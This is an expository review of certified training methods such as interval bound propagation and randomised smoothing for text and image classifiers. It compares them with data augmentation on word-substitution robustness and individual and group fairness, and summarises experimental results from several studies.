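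The linear rule gives the correct range for the box, because the scores 0 and 2 occur at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). However, no permitted word lies at either corner. A bound computed only over the straight line between the two words would give a score of exactly 1, because the score is the same everywhere on that line.

A false alarm like this can do harm during training. If the correct label is toxic, training could make the classifier certifiable on this example by adding 0.6 to every score, which would move the interval to 0.6 to 2.6. A harmless word with the embedding (0, 0) would then score 0.6 and be flagged as toxic. No other choice of parameters after the embedding would avoid this, because the box contains (0, 0) and the certificate requires the classifier to label the whole box toxic.

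### Learning an embedding that fits the box

A better embedding can remove the false alarm. Suppose the new coordinates are *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, with negative values set to zero. The first word moves to (1, 1) and the second to (1, 0), so *y*₁ is 1 throughout the new box, while *y*₂ runs from 0 to 1. The score is now *y*₁, so IBP computes it as exactly 1 and certifies the classifier, although neither word's score has changed.

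Jia and colleagues let the network learn such a transformation. They pass each fixed word embedding through a trainable linear layer, set negative values to zero, and then draw the box. The order matters because, in the example, drawing the box around the original points and then applying the linear rule would still give *y*₁ a range of 0 to 2.

They tried using the fixed embeddings directly and drawing the box before the transformation. Neither variant raised certified accuracy (the share of reviews that the network provably classifies correctly in every version) above 52.2% on development data, while their standard procedure reached 72.5%. Certified training shrank the boxes for 78% of the words that had substitutes, compared with 55% for ordinary training.

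A simpler solution might be to give all interchangeable words the same embedding, which shrinks the box to a single point. Jia and colleagues considered this for synonyms but found that chains of similar words would merge 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad" and "terrible". A list of identity words has no such chains, and merging its words amounts to Garg's blindness, which hides the word from the classifier. In the example, the second coordinate of the learned embedding still distinguishes the two words, so the classifier could use it for asymmetric counterfactuals that the developer has left out of the perturbation set.

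### The training objective

Jia and colleagues train the network by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound:

$$\min_\theta \sum_z \Big[(1-\kappa)\,L(z,\theta) + \kappa\,U(z,\theta)\Big].$$

Here *z* is a training example with its label, θ stands for the network's parameters, *L* is the ordinary loss, *U* is the upper bound that IBP computes for the loss over the perturbation set, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the comment in the worked example contains word A, the ordinary loss is about 0.05 and the bound 0.31. With κ = 0.8, the comment contributes 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.31, or about 0.26. Every rule in IBP uses ordinary arithmetic, so training can lower the bound by adjusting the parameters, as it does with any other loss.

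At the beginning of training, the bound for the full box is often too high to be a useful guide. Jia and colleagues therefore start with a box that contains only the original word and widen it gradually. A factor ε, which rises from 0 to 1, sets how far each side has moved towards its final position:

$$\ell_j \leftarrow \phi(x)_j - \varepsilon\,(\phi(x)_j - \ell_j), \qquad u_j \leftarrow \phi(x)_j + \varepsilon\,(u_j - \phi(x)_j).$$

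In the false-alarm example, if the original word lies at (1, 0), the interval for the score runs from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. It stays above the threshold until ε reaches 0.5, so training can improve the embedding before the false alarm begins. The smaller boxes are used only for training, because a certificate for ε = 0.4 would not cover the second word, which enters the box only when ε = 1.

For their convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words, Jia and colleagues raised ε to 1 and κ to 0.8 over 40 passes through the data. Using the full box from the start lowered certified accuracy on development data from 72.5% to 67.6%. For a simpler network that averages the embeddings, the same change lowered it from 68.8% to 46.6%. Holding κ at its final value throughout did not lower certified accuracy.

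Certified training can produce a network that relies on words that cannot change, which is usually unwanted. Jia and colleagues allowed no substitutes for words outside their 50,000-word vocabulary, so they deleted those words from the reviews to prevent a network from earning certificates by reading only them. For attribute swaps, however, the network is meant to rely on the unchanged words, even though some of them, such as "church", may reveal the protected attribute.

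For certified training to serve fairness, the perturbation set must also include swaps between demographic terms. The lists of similar words from robustness research do not include "boy" as a replacement for "girl", so Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) added gender pairs such as "he" and "she" in some of their experiments in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*.

### Certificates from random alterations

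Randomised smoothing produces a second kind of certificate without access to the network's internal values. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted it to word substitutions. The method turns any text classifier into a smoothed classifier, which runs the original on many randomly altered copies of the text and returns the most common label.

The method uses two sets for each word. One contains the substitutes that the certificate must cover. The other, called the sampling set, contains the words that the random alterations draw from, and can be larger. If two interchangeable words have nearly the same sampling set, random alteration makes texts containing them hard to tell apart, so the smoothed classifier must treat the texts similarly.

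For each word *i* that may change, let *o*ᵢ be the smallest overlap between its sampling set and that of any permitted substitute, as a share of the set. Ye and colleagues prove that changing the words can shift the probability of any label by at most

$$s = 1 - \prod_i o_i.$$

The product is the probability that a random version of the original text could equally well have come from the altered text. The classifier gives the same output on those versions, so the alteration can change any label's probability by at most the remaining probability, *s*. The top label therefore cannot change if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2*s*.

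Suppose one word may change and the overlap is 90%. Then *s* = 0.1, and with two labels the leading one needs a probability above 0.6. If seven words may change, each with an overlap of 90%, *s* rises to 0.52. The leading label would need a probability above 1, so no certificate is possible. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound can be derived from the label probabilities for the original text alone.

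The method usually has to estimate those probabilities from a sample. If 800 of 1,000 random versions receive the label "harmless", the true probability is above about 0.77 with 99% confidence, which is enough for a certificate in the one-word example. If only 610 receive that label, the lower limit is about 0.57, so the method would withhold the certificate even though the true probability may exceed 0.6.

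The certificate can therefore be wrong, unlike one from IBP. At a significance level of 1%, one of the settings Ye and colleagues mention, the test has at most a 1% chance of certifying a text that does not meet the condition. Across 10,000 such texts, it could issue up to 100 false certificates on average. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also gives a statistical guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. Its method gives no answer when the two leading labels are too close.

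The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. A website that wants it must make its decisions with that classifier, which means running the original network many times on each comment.

Ye and colleagues train the original classifier on randomly altered texts with their original labels, so smoothing combines augmented training with a proof afterwards. On film reviews, their convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 79.7% for Jia's method in the same test. On Amazon reviews the figures were 24.9% and 14.0%. The size of the sampling sets had a large effect on the film reviews:

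| Maximum size of sampling set | Accuracy on original reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets overlap too little, and sets large enough to overlap well change the meaning of the text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows how severely this change in meaning can reduce accuracy. With random replacements anywhere in the text, the accuracy of a classifier for text and images fell from 100% to 76% when a tenth of the words were replaced, and to 4% when half were. When only words added at the end could be replaced, accuracy was still 89% with half of them replaced.

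Attribute swaps allow a special case that avoids most of this damage. If the sampling set for every identity word is the complete list of identity words, the overlap is 100% and *s* = 0, while the rest of the comment stays unchanged. With one slot and 50 words, the smoothed classifier can average over all 50 versions instead of sampling, so its answer is guaranteed to be the same for every swap. But as with blindness, an insult that depends on the group then always gets the same label as its harmless swaps.

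### Why loose bounds train better networks

IBP also reduces accuracy. Jia's convolutional network classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly after ordinary training and 81% after certified training. The certified network reached only 86% on its own training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggested that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help.

Work on images has since shown that tighter bounds often make training worse. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes two findings that help to explain this. Tighter methods can make the training loss jump abruptly when the parameters change, which makes it harder to minimise. Training with IBP also makes the network's intervals narrower, which training with the other methods does not do.

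Researchers therefore usually train with IBP and keep tighter methods for checking the finished network, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains. Complete verifiers, the most thorough checkers, repeatedly split the problem into cases, for example according to whether a hidden value is positive or negative, and compute a separate bound for each. Given enough time, they can give a definite answer for every input, including those on which IBP gives a false alarm.

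This division of labour has also changed the training objective. MTL-IBP, a leading method, replaces the ordinary loss in Jia's formula with the loss on an altered image that an attack finds. SABR, another, uses an attack to choose a point in the perturbation set and applies IBP only to a small box around it. These training losses are no longer proven upper bounds, because the attack may miss the worst alteration and the small box leaves out part of the set. Researchers still call this certified training, although the proof comes entirely from the verifier, which runs after training.

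Melis and colleagues add a teacher, a network already trained on attacked images. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a second network to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on attacked images while also lowering the IBP bound. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. The teacher classified 88.7% of the original images correctly and 72.4% under a strong attack, but the verifier could not prove the teacher's answer for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The second network was provably correct on 65.1% of images, but its accuracy on the original images was lower than the teacher's, at 79.2%. When pixels could change by up to 8 steps, its accuracy on the original images was 20 points below the teacher's.

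The weight on the IBP bound controls much of this trade-off. Melis and colleagues tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. Lowering the weight raised ordinary accuracy throughout. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but below a certain weight most of the certificates disappeared.

### How researchers compare methods now

Each method has two reported accuracies, and it can look better than another simply because its developers chose a different balance between them. Unequal effort in choosing the training settings also distorts comparisons. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods with systematically chosen settings and found that the claimed advantage of recent methods dropped significantly.

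In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that even a well-tuned single result is not enough, so they compare Pareto fronts instead. A trained network belongs to its method's front if no other network from that method does at least as well on both accuracies and better on one. For each method and benchmark, they used an automated search to try 300 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the weights in the loss and how fast the perturbation set widens.

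The table combines their results with those of Melis and colleagues. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. For the Tiny ImageNet results, each pixel value can change by one step.

| Method and source of result | CIFAR-10, 2 steps | CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, *CTBENCH* | 67.5%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 26.8%, 19.8% |
| IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2%, 56.0% | 51.0%, 35.4% | 32.1%, 21.6% |
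| MTL-IBP, *CTBENCH* | 78.8%, 64.4% | 54.3%, 35.4% | 36.0%, 27.7% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.2%, 35.3% | 39.8%, 30.7% |
| AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |

Melis and colleagues present AD-CERT as the new state of the art among networks of the usual type, with certified accuracy averaging 0.37 points above the best earlier results on these three benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues count only differences of more than 0.5 points, because repeating training with different random seeds shifted results by about that much. AD-CERT's gains are too small to count by this standard. On Tiny ImageNet, better settings for the older MTL-IBP produced a certified accuracy 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. AD-CERT might also improve after an equally thorough search for better settings.

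Newer methods have clearly improved on plain IBP for small changes to the image, but have made little progress for larger ones. At 8 steps, plain IBP has about the same certified accuracy as its successors and is about three points behind in ordinary accuracy. The best certified accuracy Melis and colleagues list for 8 steps is 40.4%, achieved by SortNet, which uses a different kind of network designed to limit how fast the output can change as the input changes.

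Kaulen and colleagues also found that plain IBP did better when training gave the ordinary loss more weight than recent work had, especially early on. In Jia's experiments on text, introducing the bound gradually through κ had not helped, so the best schedule may depend on the task.

All these figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use to report results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their main comparison fair. When they instead chose settings on separate images from CIFAR-10, every method did worse at 2 steps.

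Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Checking the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2 steps took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged.

Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other kinds of perturbation, and swapping an attribute is very different from slightly changing every pixel. Attribute swaps can take much less computation to verify. For a comment with one slot for a country name, running all 160 versions gives the same definite answer as a complete verifier. A developer can then train with the loose bound and use the exhaustive check to rule out any false alarms.

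## What experiments comparing the two routes found

Three studies tested certified training on text classifiers and got different results. Jia and colleagues found that it gave far higher accuracy than data augmentation when an attacker could replace any word with a similar one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on swapped identity words and found almost no difference on average. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that certified training narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups of people, but did not compare it with augmentation.

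The three studies date from 2019 to 2021, and their networks are small by today's standards. Zhang's had three layers of ten hidden units each. The largest was BERT, an early language model.

### Accuracy when an attacker changes words

Jia and colleagues tested networks on two tasks. In one, a network labels film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, known as SNLI, it classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. Each word had at most eight permitted substitutes. Jia and colleagues augmented the training data with four randomly altered copies of every example.

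A film review has too many altered versions to test them all, so the experiments estimated upper and lower limits on worst-case accuracy. A genetic algorithm kept 60 altered versions of a text and spent 40 rounds changing and recombining them to find one that the network misclassified. Accuracy under this attack is an upper limit, because the algorithm can miss a harmful version. The share of texts that interval bound propagation (IBP) can certify is a lower limit. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under attack, then certified accuracy.

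| Task and network | Ordinary training | Augmented | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, averaged embeddings | 9.6%, 0.8% | 34.6%, 3.5% | 70.5%, 68.9% |
| Film reviews, convolutional | 7.9%, 0.1% | 35.2%, 0.3% | 75.0%, 74.2% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 6.9%, 0.0% | 33.0%, 0.0% | 64.7%, 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed embeddings | 40.5%, 2.3% | 68.5%, 7.7% | 75.0%, 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3%, 1.4% | 70.8%, 1.4% | 73.7%, 72.4% |

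After certified training, the convolutional network's worst-case accuracy on the 1,000 test reviews lies between 74.2% (the certified lower bound) and 75.0% (the upper bound from the attack). After data augmentation, it lies between 0.3% and 35.2%. The 0.3% does not prove that the augmented network is fragile, because interval bounds are loose on networks that did not train with them. But the attack found real failures, which cut accuracy to 35.2%. A network that called every review positive would score about 50% under any attack, since half the reviews in this collection are positive.

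Jia and colleagues varied the number of random copies per example from 1 to 64. Adding more copies helped only a little, and no setting came close to certified training's accuracy under attack. Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered text in both tasks, with a drop from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

The networks also differed in how many word substitutions it took to change their answers. Changing "found" to "discovered" in one review switched the ordinary network's answer from negative to positive, while another review took 15 changes. Certified training nearly eliminated the errors that took many changes, so the attack either succeeded after a couple of substitutions or failed. Augmented training left many of the errors that took more changes, because random copies cover few of the possible combinations of substitutions.

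When the attack fooled the certified network, the review was usually a borderline case. The network had been more than 70% confident of the right answer in only 14% of these failures, compared with 87% of the augmented network's failures. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning sign for the certified network but not for the augmented one.

### Discriminatory texts repaired

Zhang and colleagues measured how many discriminatory texts each method repaired. They tested 16 settings, which combined two sets of comments (from Wikipedia and from a competition run by Jigsaw and Google), two kinds of network (LSTM and GRU, which both process a text one word at a time), and four protected attributes. In each setting, their search tool ADF altered comments from the test data until an attribute swap changed the original network's label. ADF produced an average of 155,690 of these discriminatory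 texts per setting. After retraining, they counted the texts whose label no longer changed under any swap.

For augmented training, they ran the same search on the training comments and added a random 5% of the texts it found. For certified training, they used Jia's method. Each cell gives the percentage repaired by augmented training, then by certified training. The averages are calculated from Zhang's figures.

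| Network and comments | Country | Ethnic group | Race | Religion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Wikipedia | 72.4, 54.9 | 70.2, 64.1 | 64.2, 61.8 | 54.2, 63.4 | 65.3, 61.1 |
| LSTM, Jigsaw | 71.6, 51.5 | 70.4, 55.6 | 58.5, 60.4 | 63.8, 55.5 | 66.1, 55.8 |
| GRU, Wikipedia | 48.6, 66.3 | 66.2, 71.0 | 58.1, 65.8 | 51.0, 59.8 | 56.0, 65.7 |
| GRU, Jigsaw | 64.1, 57.9 | 56.6, 61.4 | 53.5, 66.3 | 40.4, 59.8 | 53.7, 61.4 |

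Over all 16 settings, augmented training repaired 60.2% of the texts and certified training 61.0%. Zhang and colleagues call the two improvements similar, but which method did better depended on the kind of network. On LSTMs, augmented training repaired 65.7% and certified training 58.4%, and augmented training did better in six of the eight settings. On GRUs, augmented training repaired 54.8% and certified training 63.5%, and certified training did better in seven of the eight.

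The bounds may explain part of this. Jia's certified LSTM was also weaker than the other networks, probably because errors in the bounds grow over a long chain of calculations. A GRU performs fewer operations per word, so its bounds may be tighter. Tighter bounds would not explain why augmentation did worse on GRUs. Each network was also tested on different texts, which ADF had found by searching for that network's weaknesses, so some of the difference may come from the texts.

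The percentages are less precise than the number of texts suggests, because ADF makes up to 1,000 variants of each discriminatory text it starts from. In the search runs that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, ADF produced an average of about 155,000 discriminatory texts per setting from about 175 starting texts, and no setting had more than 283 starting texts. If the test texts were generated the same way, each percentage in the table is based on variants of fewer than 300 comments.

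The choice of search can also affect which method repairs more. Zhang and colleagues used the faster of two versions of ADF, which replaces the most influential word in a comment. The slower version tries every permitted replacement. For ethnic group on the Jigsaw GRU, retraining on the slower version's texts raised the share repaired from 56.6% to 62.0%, just above the 61.4% for certified training.

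#### A test that favours augmentation

ADF produced both the test texts and the texts for augmented training, which probably gave augmentation an advantage. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) shows how large such an effect can be. It describes a toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The classifier was trained with logit pairing, which penalises differences in output between a comment and its altered copy. The copies were made by swapping Garg's 50 identity words.

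The share of new pairs of the same kind that got matching labels rose from 78.4% to 98.3%, so mismatches fell by about 92%. On pairs in which a language model had rewritten the comment to be about another group, the share rose only from 76.7% to 86.3%, and mismatches fell by about 41%. Augmentation's 60.2% in Zhang's experiment may likewise overstate how well it would work on swaps made differently.

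The same study found that some mismatches do not need to be fixed. Annotators judged 500 pairs of comments made by word replacement or rewriting. For about a fifth of the pairs, most annotators did not think the two comments should be treated the same. For example, annotators often objected to treating a sentence that begins "You boys don't go fishing" like one that begins "You Hindus", because the second can read as mockery.

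#### What the repair rate leaves out

A high repair rate does not mean a classifier is accurate, since one that labels every comment harmless would repair 100% of the texts. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of the original text classifiers but not of the retrained ones, so readers cannot tell whether either method improved consistency by making the classifiers less accurate.

Even the original accuracies on the Wikipedia comments, 89.9% and 90.7%, are hard to interpret. In the similar collection that Dixon and colleagues used, 9.6% of the test comments were toxic. If Zhang's test data had the same share, labeling every comment non-toxic would have been about 90% accurate.

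The experiment also lacked a control in which the same network was retrained on the original data from a different random start. ADF pushes comments towards the decision boundary, so the original network probably classified many of the test texts by a narrow margin, and retraining alone might repair some of them by chance. It is therefore unclear how much of the 60% is due to either method.

It is also unclear which perturbations the certified networks were trained against. Zhang and colleagues write that certified training covers "all the potential sensitive tokens", but they do not list the substitutions or say whether these included the similar words that ADF uses to alter the rest of a comment.

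The results include no certified rates, but the repair rates imply an upper limit. If the perturbation set contained the swaps used in the test, a certificate would guarantee that those swaps could not change a text's label, so every certified text would count as repaired. On average, therefore, at most 61.0% of the test texts could have been certified. The true figure may be much lower, because IBP often fails to certify a network's behaviour even when it is consistent.

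### Error rates across groups

Pruksachatkun and colleagues measured group fairness rather than the effect of swapping words. They trained some classifiers to detect toxic comments in a larger Jigsaw collection, where the groups were defined by gender and sexual orientation. They trained others to predict a person's occupation from a biography, where the groups were men and women.

For each kind of error rate, they added up the differences between the groups and the overall rate:

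$$\text{gap} = \sum_z |f_z - f_{\text{overall}}|.$$

Here *f* is the true positive rate or the false positive rate, and *z* runs over the groups. For example, if the overall true positive rate is 80% and three groups have rates of 70%, 80% and 85%, the gap is 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.15.

They used IBP to train a convolutional network and SAFER, Ye and colleagues' randomised smoothing method, to train BERT. The table shows the results on toxic comments. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one.

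| Network and training | AUC | False positive gap | True positive gap | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 |
| Convolutional, IBP | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| Convolutional, IBP with gender swaps | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.237 |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 |
| BERT, SAFER | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 |
| BERT, SAFER with gender swaps | 0.968 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.347 |

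IBP reduced the summed gaps by almost two thirds and SAFER by about half, even without gender swaps in the perturbation sets. Adding the swaps made the gaps larger again. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this happened because their list covered only male and female terms, and so may have helped only comments that mention men or women.

For occupations, where the groups were only men and women, the gender swaps helped:

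| Network and training | Accuracy | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 78.7% | 0.131 |
| Convolutional, IBP | 74.3% | 0.127 |
| Convolutional, IBP with gender swaps | 74.9% | 0.104 |
| BERT, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.148 |
| BERT, SAFER | 74.4% | 0.134 |
| BERT, SAFER with gender swaps | 76.1% | 0.097 |

In all four comparisons, adding gender swaps also raised AUC or accuracy. This is surprising because a larger perturbation set is a stricter requirement, which usually makes a classifier less accurate. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report one figure per method and no spread over repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the differences.

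#### Small gaps from rare flags

The gaps can shrink simply because a classifier flags fewer comments. Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out that a model with a true positive rate of zero for every group has a true positive gap of zero. The same is true of false positives. AUC would not show this, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a classifier can rank comments well while scoring nearly all of them below the threshold.

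This may be part of what happened with IBP. We would expect a false positive gap of 0.005 from a network that almost never flags a harmless comment. With gender swaps, the false positive gap rose to 0.062, but AUC recovered most of its loss and the true positive gap fell slightly. That network may have flagged more comments, which could make it more useful despite its larger total gap. The error rates would settle the question, but Pruksachatkun and colleagues report only the gaps.

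They suggest instead that certified training makes a network rely less on gender words. To test this, they used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. In 488 comments, gender words appeared among the five most important words 37 times for the ordinary convolutional network and 23 times for the certified one. However, they chose comments that the ordinary network had wrongly flagged and the certified network had got right. Such comments are more likely than others to show an improvement.

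#### Comparison with debiasing methods

The alternatives in this study were three debiasing methods. Instance weighting gives some training examples more influence than others. HardDebias removes the gender direction from the word embeddings. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second network that predicts the protected group.

On toxic comments, none of the approaches other than IBP changed the summed gaps much, leaving them between 0.491 and 0.525. On occupations, their gaps were between 0.106 and 0.118, smaller than the 0.127 for plain IBP. Only IBP with gender swaps was fairer than the other approaches on occupations, and only slightly, although Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that IBP was fairer on both datasets.

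Combining methods gave mixed results. IBP with instance weighting had the smallest summed gap on toxic comments, 0.165, but also the lowest AUC, 0.889. IBP with HardDebias had a gap of 0.459 on toxic comments, far worse than IBP alone, but the smallest gap of any convolutional network on occupations, 0.101.

The BERT experiment comes closest to testing augmentation in this study, because SAFER includes augmented training. But the study did not include BERT trained on the altered texts without smoothing, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from augmentation.

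### How much the size of the perturbation set explains

The clearest evidence on size comes from *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, which compared the methods on perturbation sets small enough to check in full. The sets allowed up to three synonym swaps or three typos in a sentence from a film review, or up to two typos in a news article. A classifier got credit for a text only if it labelled every version correctly.

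| Permitted changes | Most versions of one text | Ordinary | Random augmentation | Training on attacks | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, film reviews | 5,136 | 69.8% | 71.6% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Typos, news | 260,282 | 65.1% | 72.0% | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| Typos, film reviews | 1,436,026 | 10.3% | 13.7% | 25.8% | 73.1% |

As the sets grew, certified training's lead over random augmentation rose from 5 points to 15 and then 59. Jia's results fit the same pattern. The best certified network led the best augmented one by 4 points on SNLI, where the attacker could change only one sentence, and by 40 points on film reviews, which can be hundreds of words long. But these tasks differ in more than size, since two typos in a news article change a much smaller share of the text than three typos in a single sentence.

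A comment with one slot for a country name has 160 versions, fewer than the sets in the table, so augmentation should do nearly as well. This is a plausible explanation for the near-tie in Zhang's experiment, but it is an inference, and it leaves out the other words that ADF changed, about three in a typical comment, each to one of ten similar words. An 81-word comment, the average length in the Wikipedia collection, has about 85 million versions of that kind. An augmented network could learn to treat one version consistently under every swap of country name and still fail on another.

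### Random copies and targeted copies

Jia and colleagues augmented with random copies, while Zhang and colleagues searched for copies on which the classifier failed. Jia and colleagues considered training on attacks but rejected it as too slow, so their results compare certified training with a weak form of augmentation.

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) tested stronger forms of augmentation. In one experiment, news articles could contain up to two swapped pairs of neighbouring letters and up to two mistyped letters. A model trained on randomly altered copies classified 68.2% of the articles correctly in every version. Training on copies altered by HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose damaging changes, raised this to 84.9%, which closed most of the gap to the 86.9% reached by interval training.

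Training on attacks can also make a network seem more robust than it is. In the experiment with typos in film reviews, the network trained on HotFlip's examples was 74.9% accurate when HotFlip attacked it again, but only 25.8% accurate when the researchers tried every version. Kaulen and colleagues and Melis and colleagues warn that image classifiers may also resist the attacks used in training but fail against stronger ones. Zhang's augmented networks could have this weakness too, since the same search produced their training and test texts.

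Certified training can fail in the opposite way, by lowering ordinary accuracy too much. In another experiment from the 2020 study, sentences from film reviews could contain one swapped pair of letters and one mistyped letter. Interval training raised worst-case accuracy from 23.0% to 47.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 77.0% to 58.8%. Positive and negative sentences are about equally common in this collection, so a network that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on both measures.

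The study's own method, A3T, combines the two routes. It searches for damaging letter swaps, draws a box around the possible mistyped letters in each result, and trains on the worst bound. On the same sentences, its accuracy was 48.7% in the worst case and 70.2% on unaltered text. One version of A3T had higher worst-case accuracy than both kinds of augmentation in all nine experiments that compared them.

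### What each yardstick rewards

The three main studies also differ in whether their fairness measures require correct predictions. A classifier that gives every text the same label would score perfectly on a measure that only checks whether similar texts get the same label, but it would lose points for wrong labels on a measure that also requires correctness.

| Study | Requirement | Score for always giving the same label |
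|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, film reviews | Correct label on altered reviews | About 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same label after every swap | 100% repaired |
| Pruksachatkun and colleagues | Equal error rates across groups | Gap of 0, the best possible |

Only Jia's measure penalises consistent mistakes. It gives the strongest evidence for certified training, but it tests synonym substitutions rather than identity swaps. Zhang's measure is the closest to individual fairness, but accuracy after retraining is missing, so the two sets of classifiers could have nearly tied on that measure and still differed greatly in usefulness. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report AUC and accuracy, but they measure group fairness rather than individual fairness.

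Certified training's advantage may also be smaller for larger networks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reviews the evidence from images, where researchers commonly think that the best training on attacks makes networks more accurate under actual attacks than certified training does. An earlier study found that IBP did better than training on attacks, but it used relatively shallow networks and long training. The 2024 paper also shows that the best settings for certificates differ from the best settings for resisting attacks, so a comparison can favour either route depending on what the researchers tuned for.

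Recent work on certified fairness does not always compare the two routes. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) tests its training method only against others that offer some guarantee of individual fairness. This makes sense for comparing guarantees, but it does not show how fair a classifier could become on the same data without a guarantee.

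## Certificates built for individual fairness and how much they cover

The certificates of Jia and colleagues cover word substitutions in a given text. Researchers have built other certificates for records about people. These differ most in scope, which can be one person's decision, the average decision in a population, or every possible input.

Wicker and colleagues define all three with a single quantity. Let *f(x)* be the score a classifier gives to person *x*, and let *d* be a fair metric of the kind in Dwork's definition. The violation at *x* is the largest change in score between *x* and anyone within a small distance *r*:

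$$V_r(x) = \max_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le r} |f(x) - f(x')|.$$

With a tolerance *t*, the three guarantees are:

- **Local:** *V*ᵣ(*x*) is at most *t* for one given person.
- **Distributional:** the average of *V*ᵣ(*x*) is at most *t* in the population that supplied the data, and in every population close enough to it.
- **Global:** *V*ᵣ(*x*) is at most *t* for every possible input.

A local guarantee for one applicant does not extend to the next. A distributional guarantee covers future applicants on average, but any one of them may still be treated unfairly. A global guarantee covers everyone, including people who could not exist. Wicker and colleagues argue that such cases, like a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan, make global proofs needlessly hard.

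### One person's decision

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) divides the work among three parties. A regulator writes a rule for who counts as similar. For example, two people might have to match in every categorical attribute except race and differ by at most a set amount in each numerical attribute, such as income. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each record into a list of numbers so that similar people get similar lists. A data consumer, such as a team that predicts credit risk, trains a classifier on those lists alone.

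To train the encoder, the producer searches for a similar person whose encoding lies too far from the original's, then adjusts the encoder to bring the two closer. A second term in the loss keeps the encoding useful for prediction. The certificate for one person then takes two steps:

1. The producer finds ε, the furthest that any coordinate of the encoding can move when a similar person replaces the original.
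2. The consumer proves that the classifier gives the same label throughout a box that extends ε in every direction around the person's encoding.

The consumer needs neither the regulator's rule nor the original record. Both steps use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which a solver maximises a linear formula under linear conditions and some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a 0-or-1 variable records whether a hidden unit is active. The solver's answers are exact, unlike interval bounds, but false alarms remain possible because the box contains encodings that don't correspond to any similar person.

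The encoders had either no hidden layer or one with 20 units, and the classifier was a logistic regression. The ordinary encoder had no fairness term in its loss. The table shows the results for a rule that lets some categorical features change freely and numerical features change slightly.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary encoder | Certified, fair encoder | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
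| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| German credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Ruoss and colleagues' method took an average of 0.02 to 1.23 seconds to certify a person, depending on the dataset, across the similarity rules they tried. When only categories could change, it certified at least 99.8% of people on every dataset except Law School, where it certified 51.1%. They attribute the low figure to giving fairness a small weight on that dataset. Under this rule, each person has a finite number of similar people, so running the classifier on all of them would show how many of the other 48.9% it actually treated unfairly.

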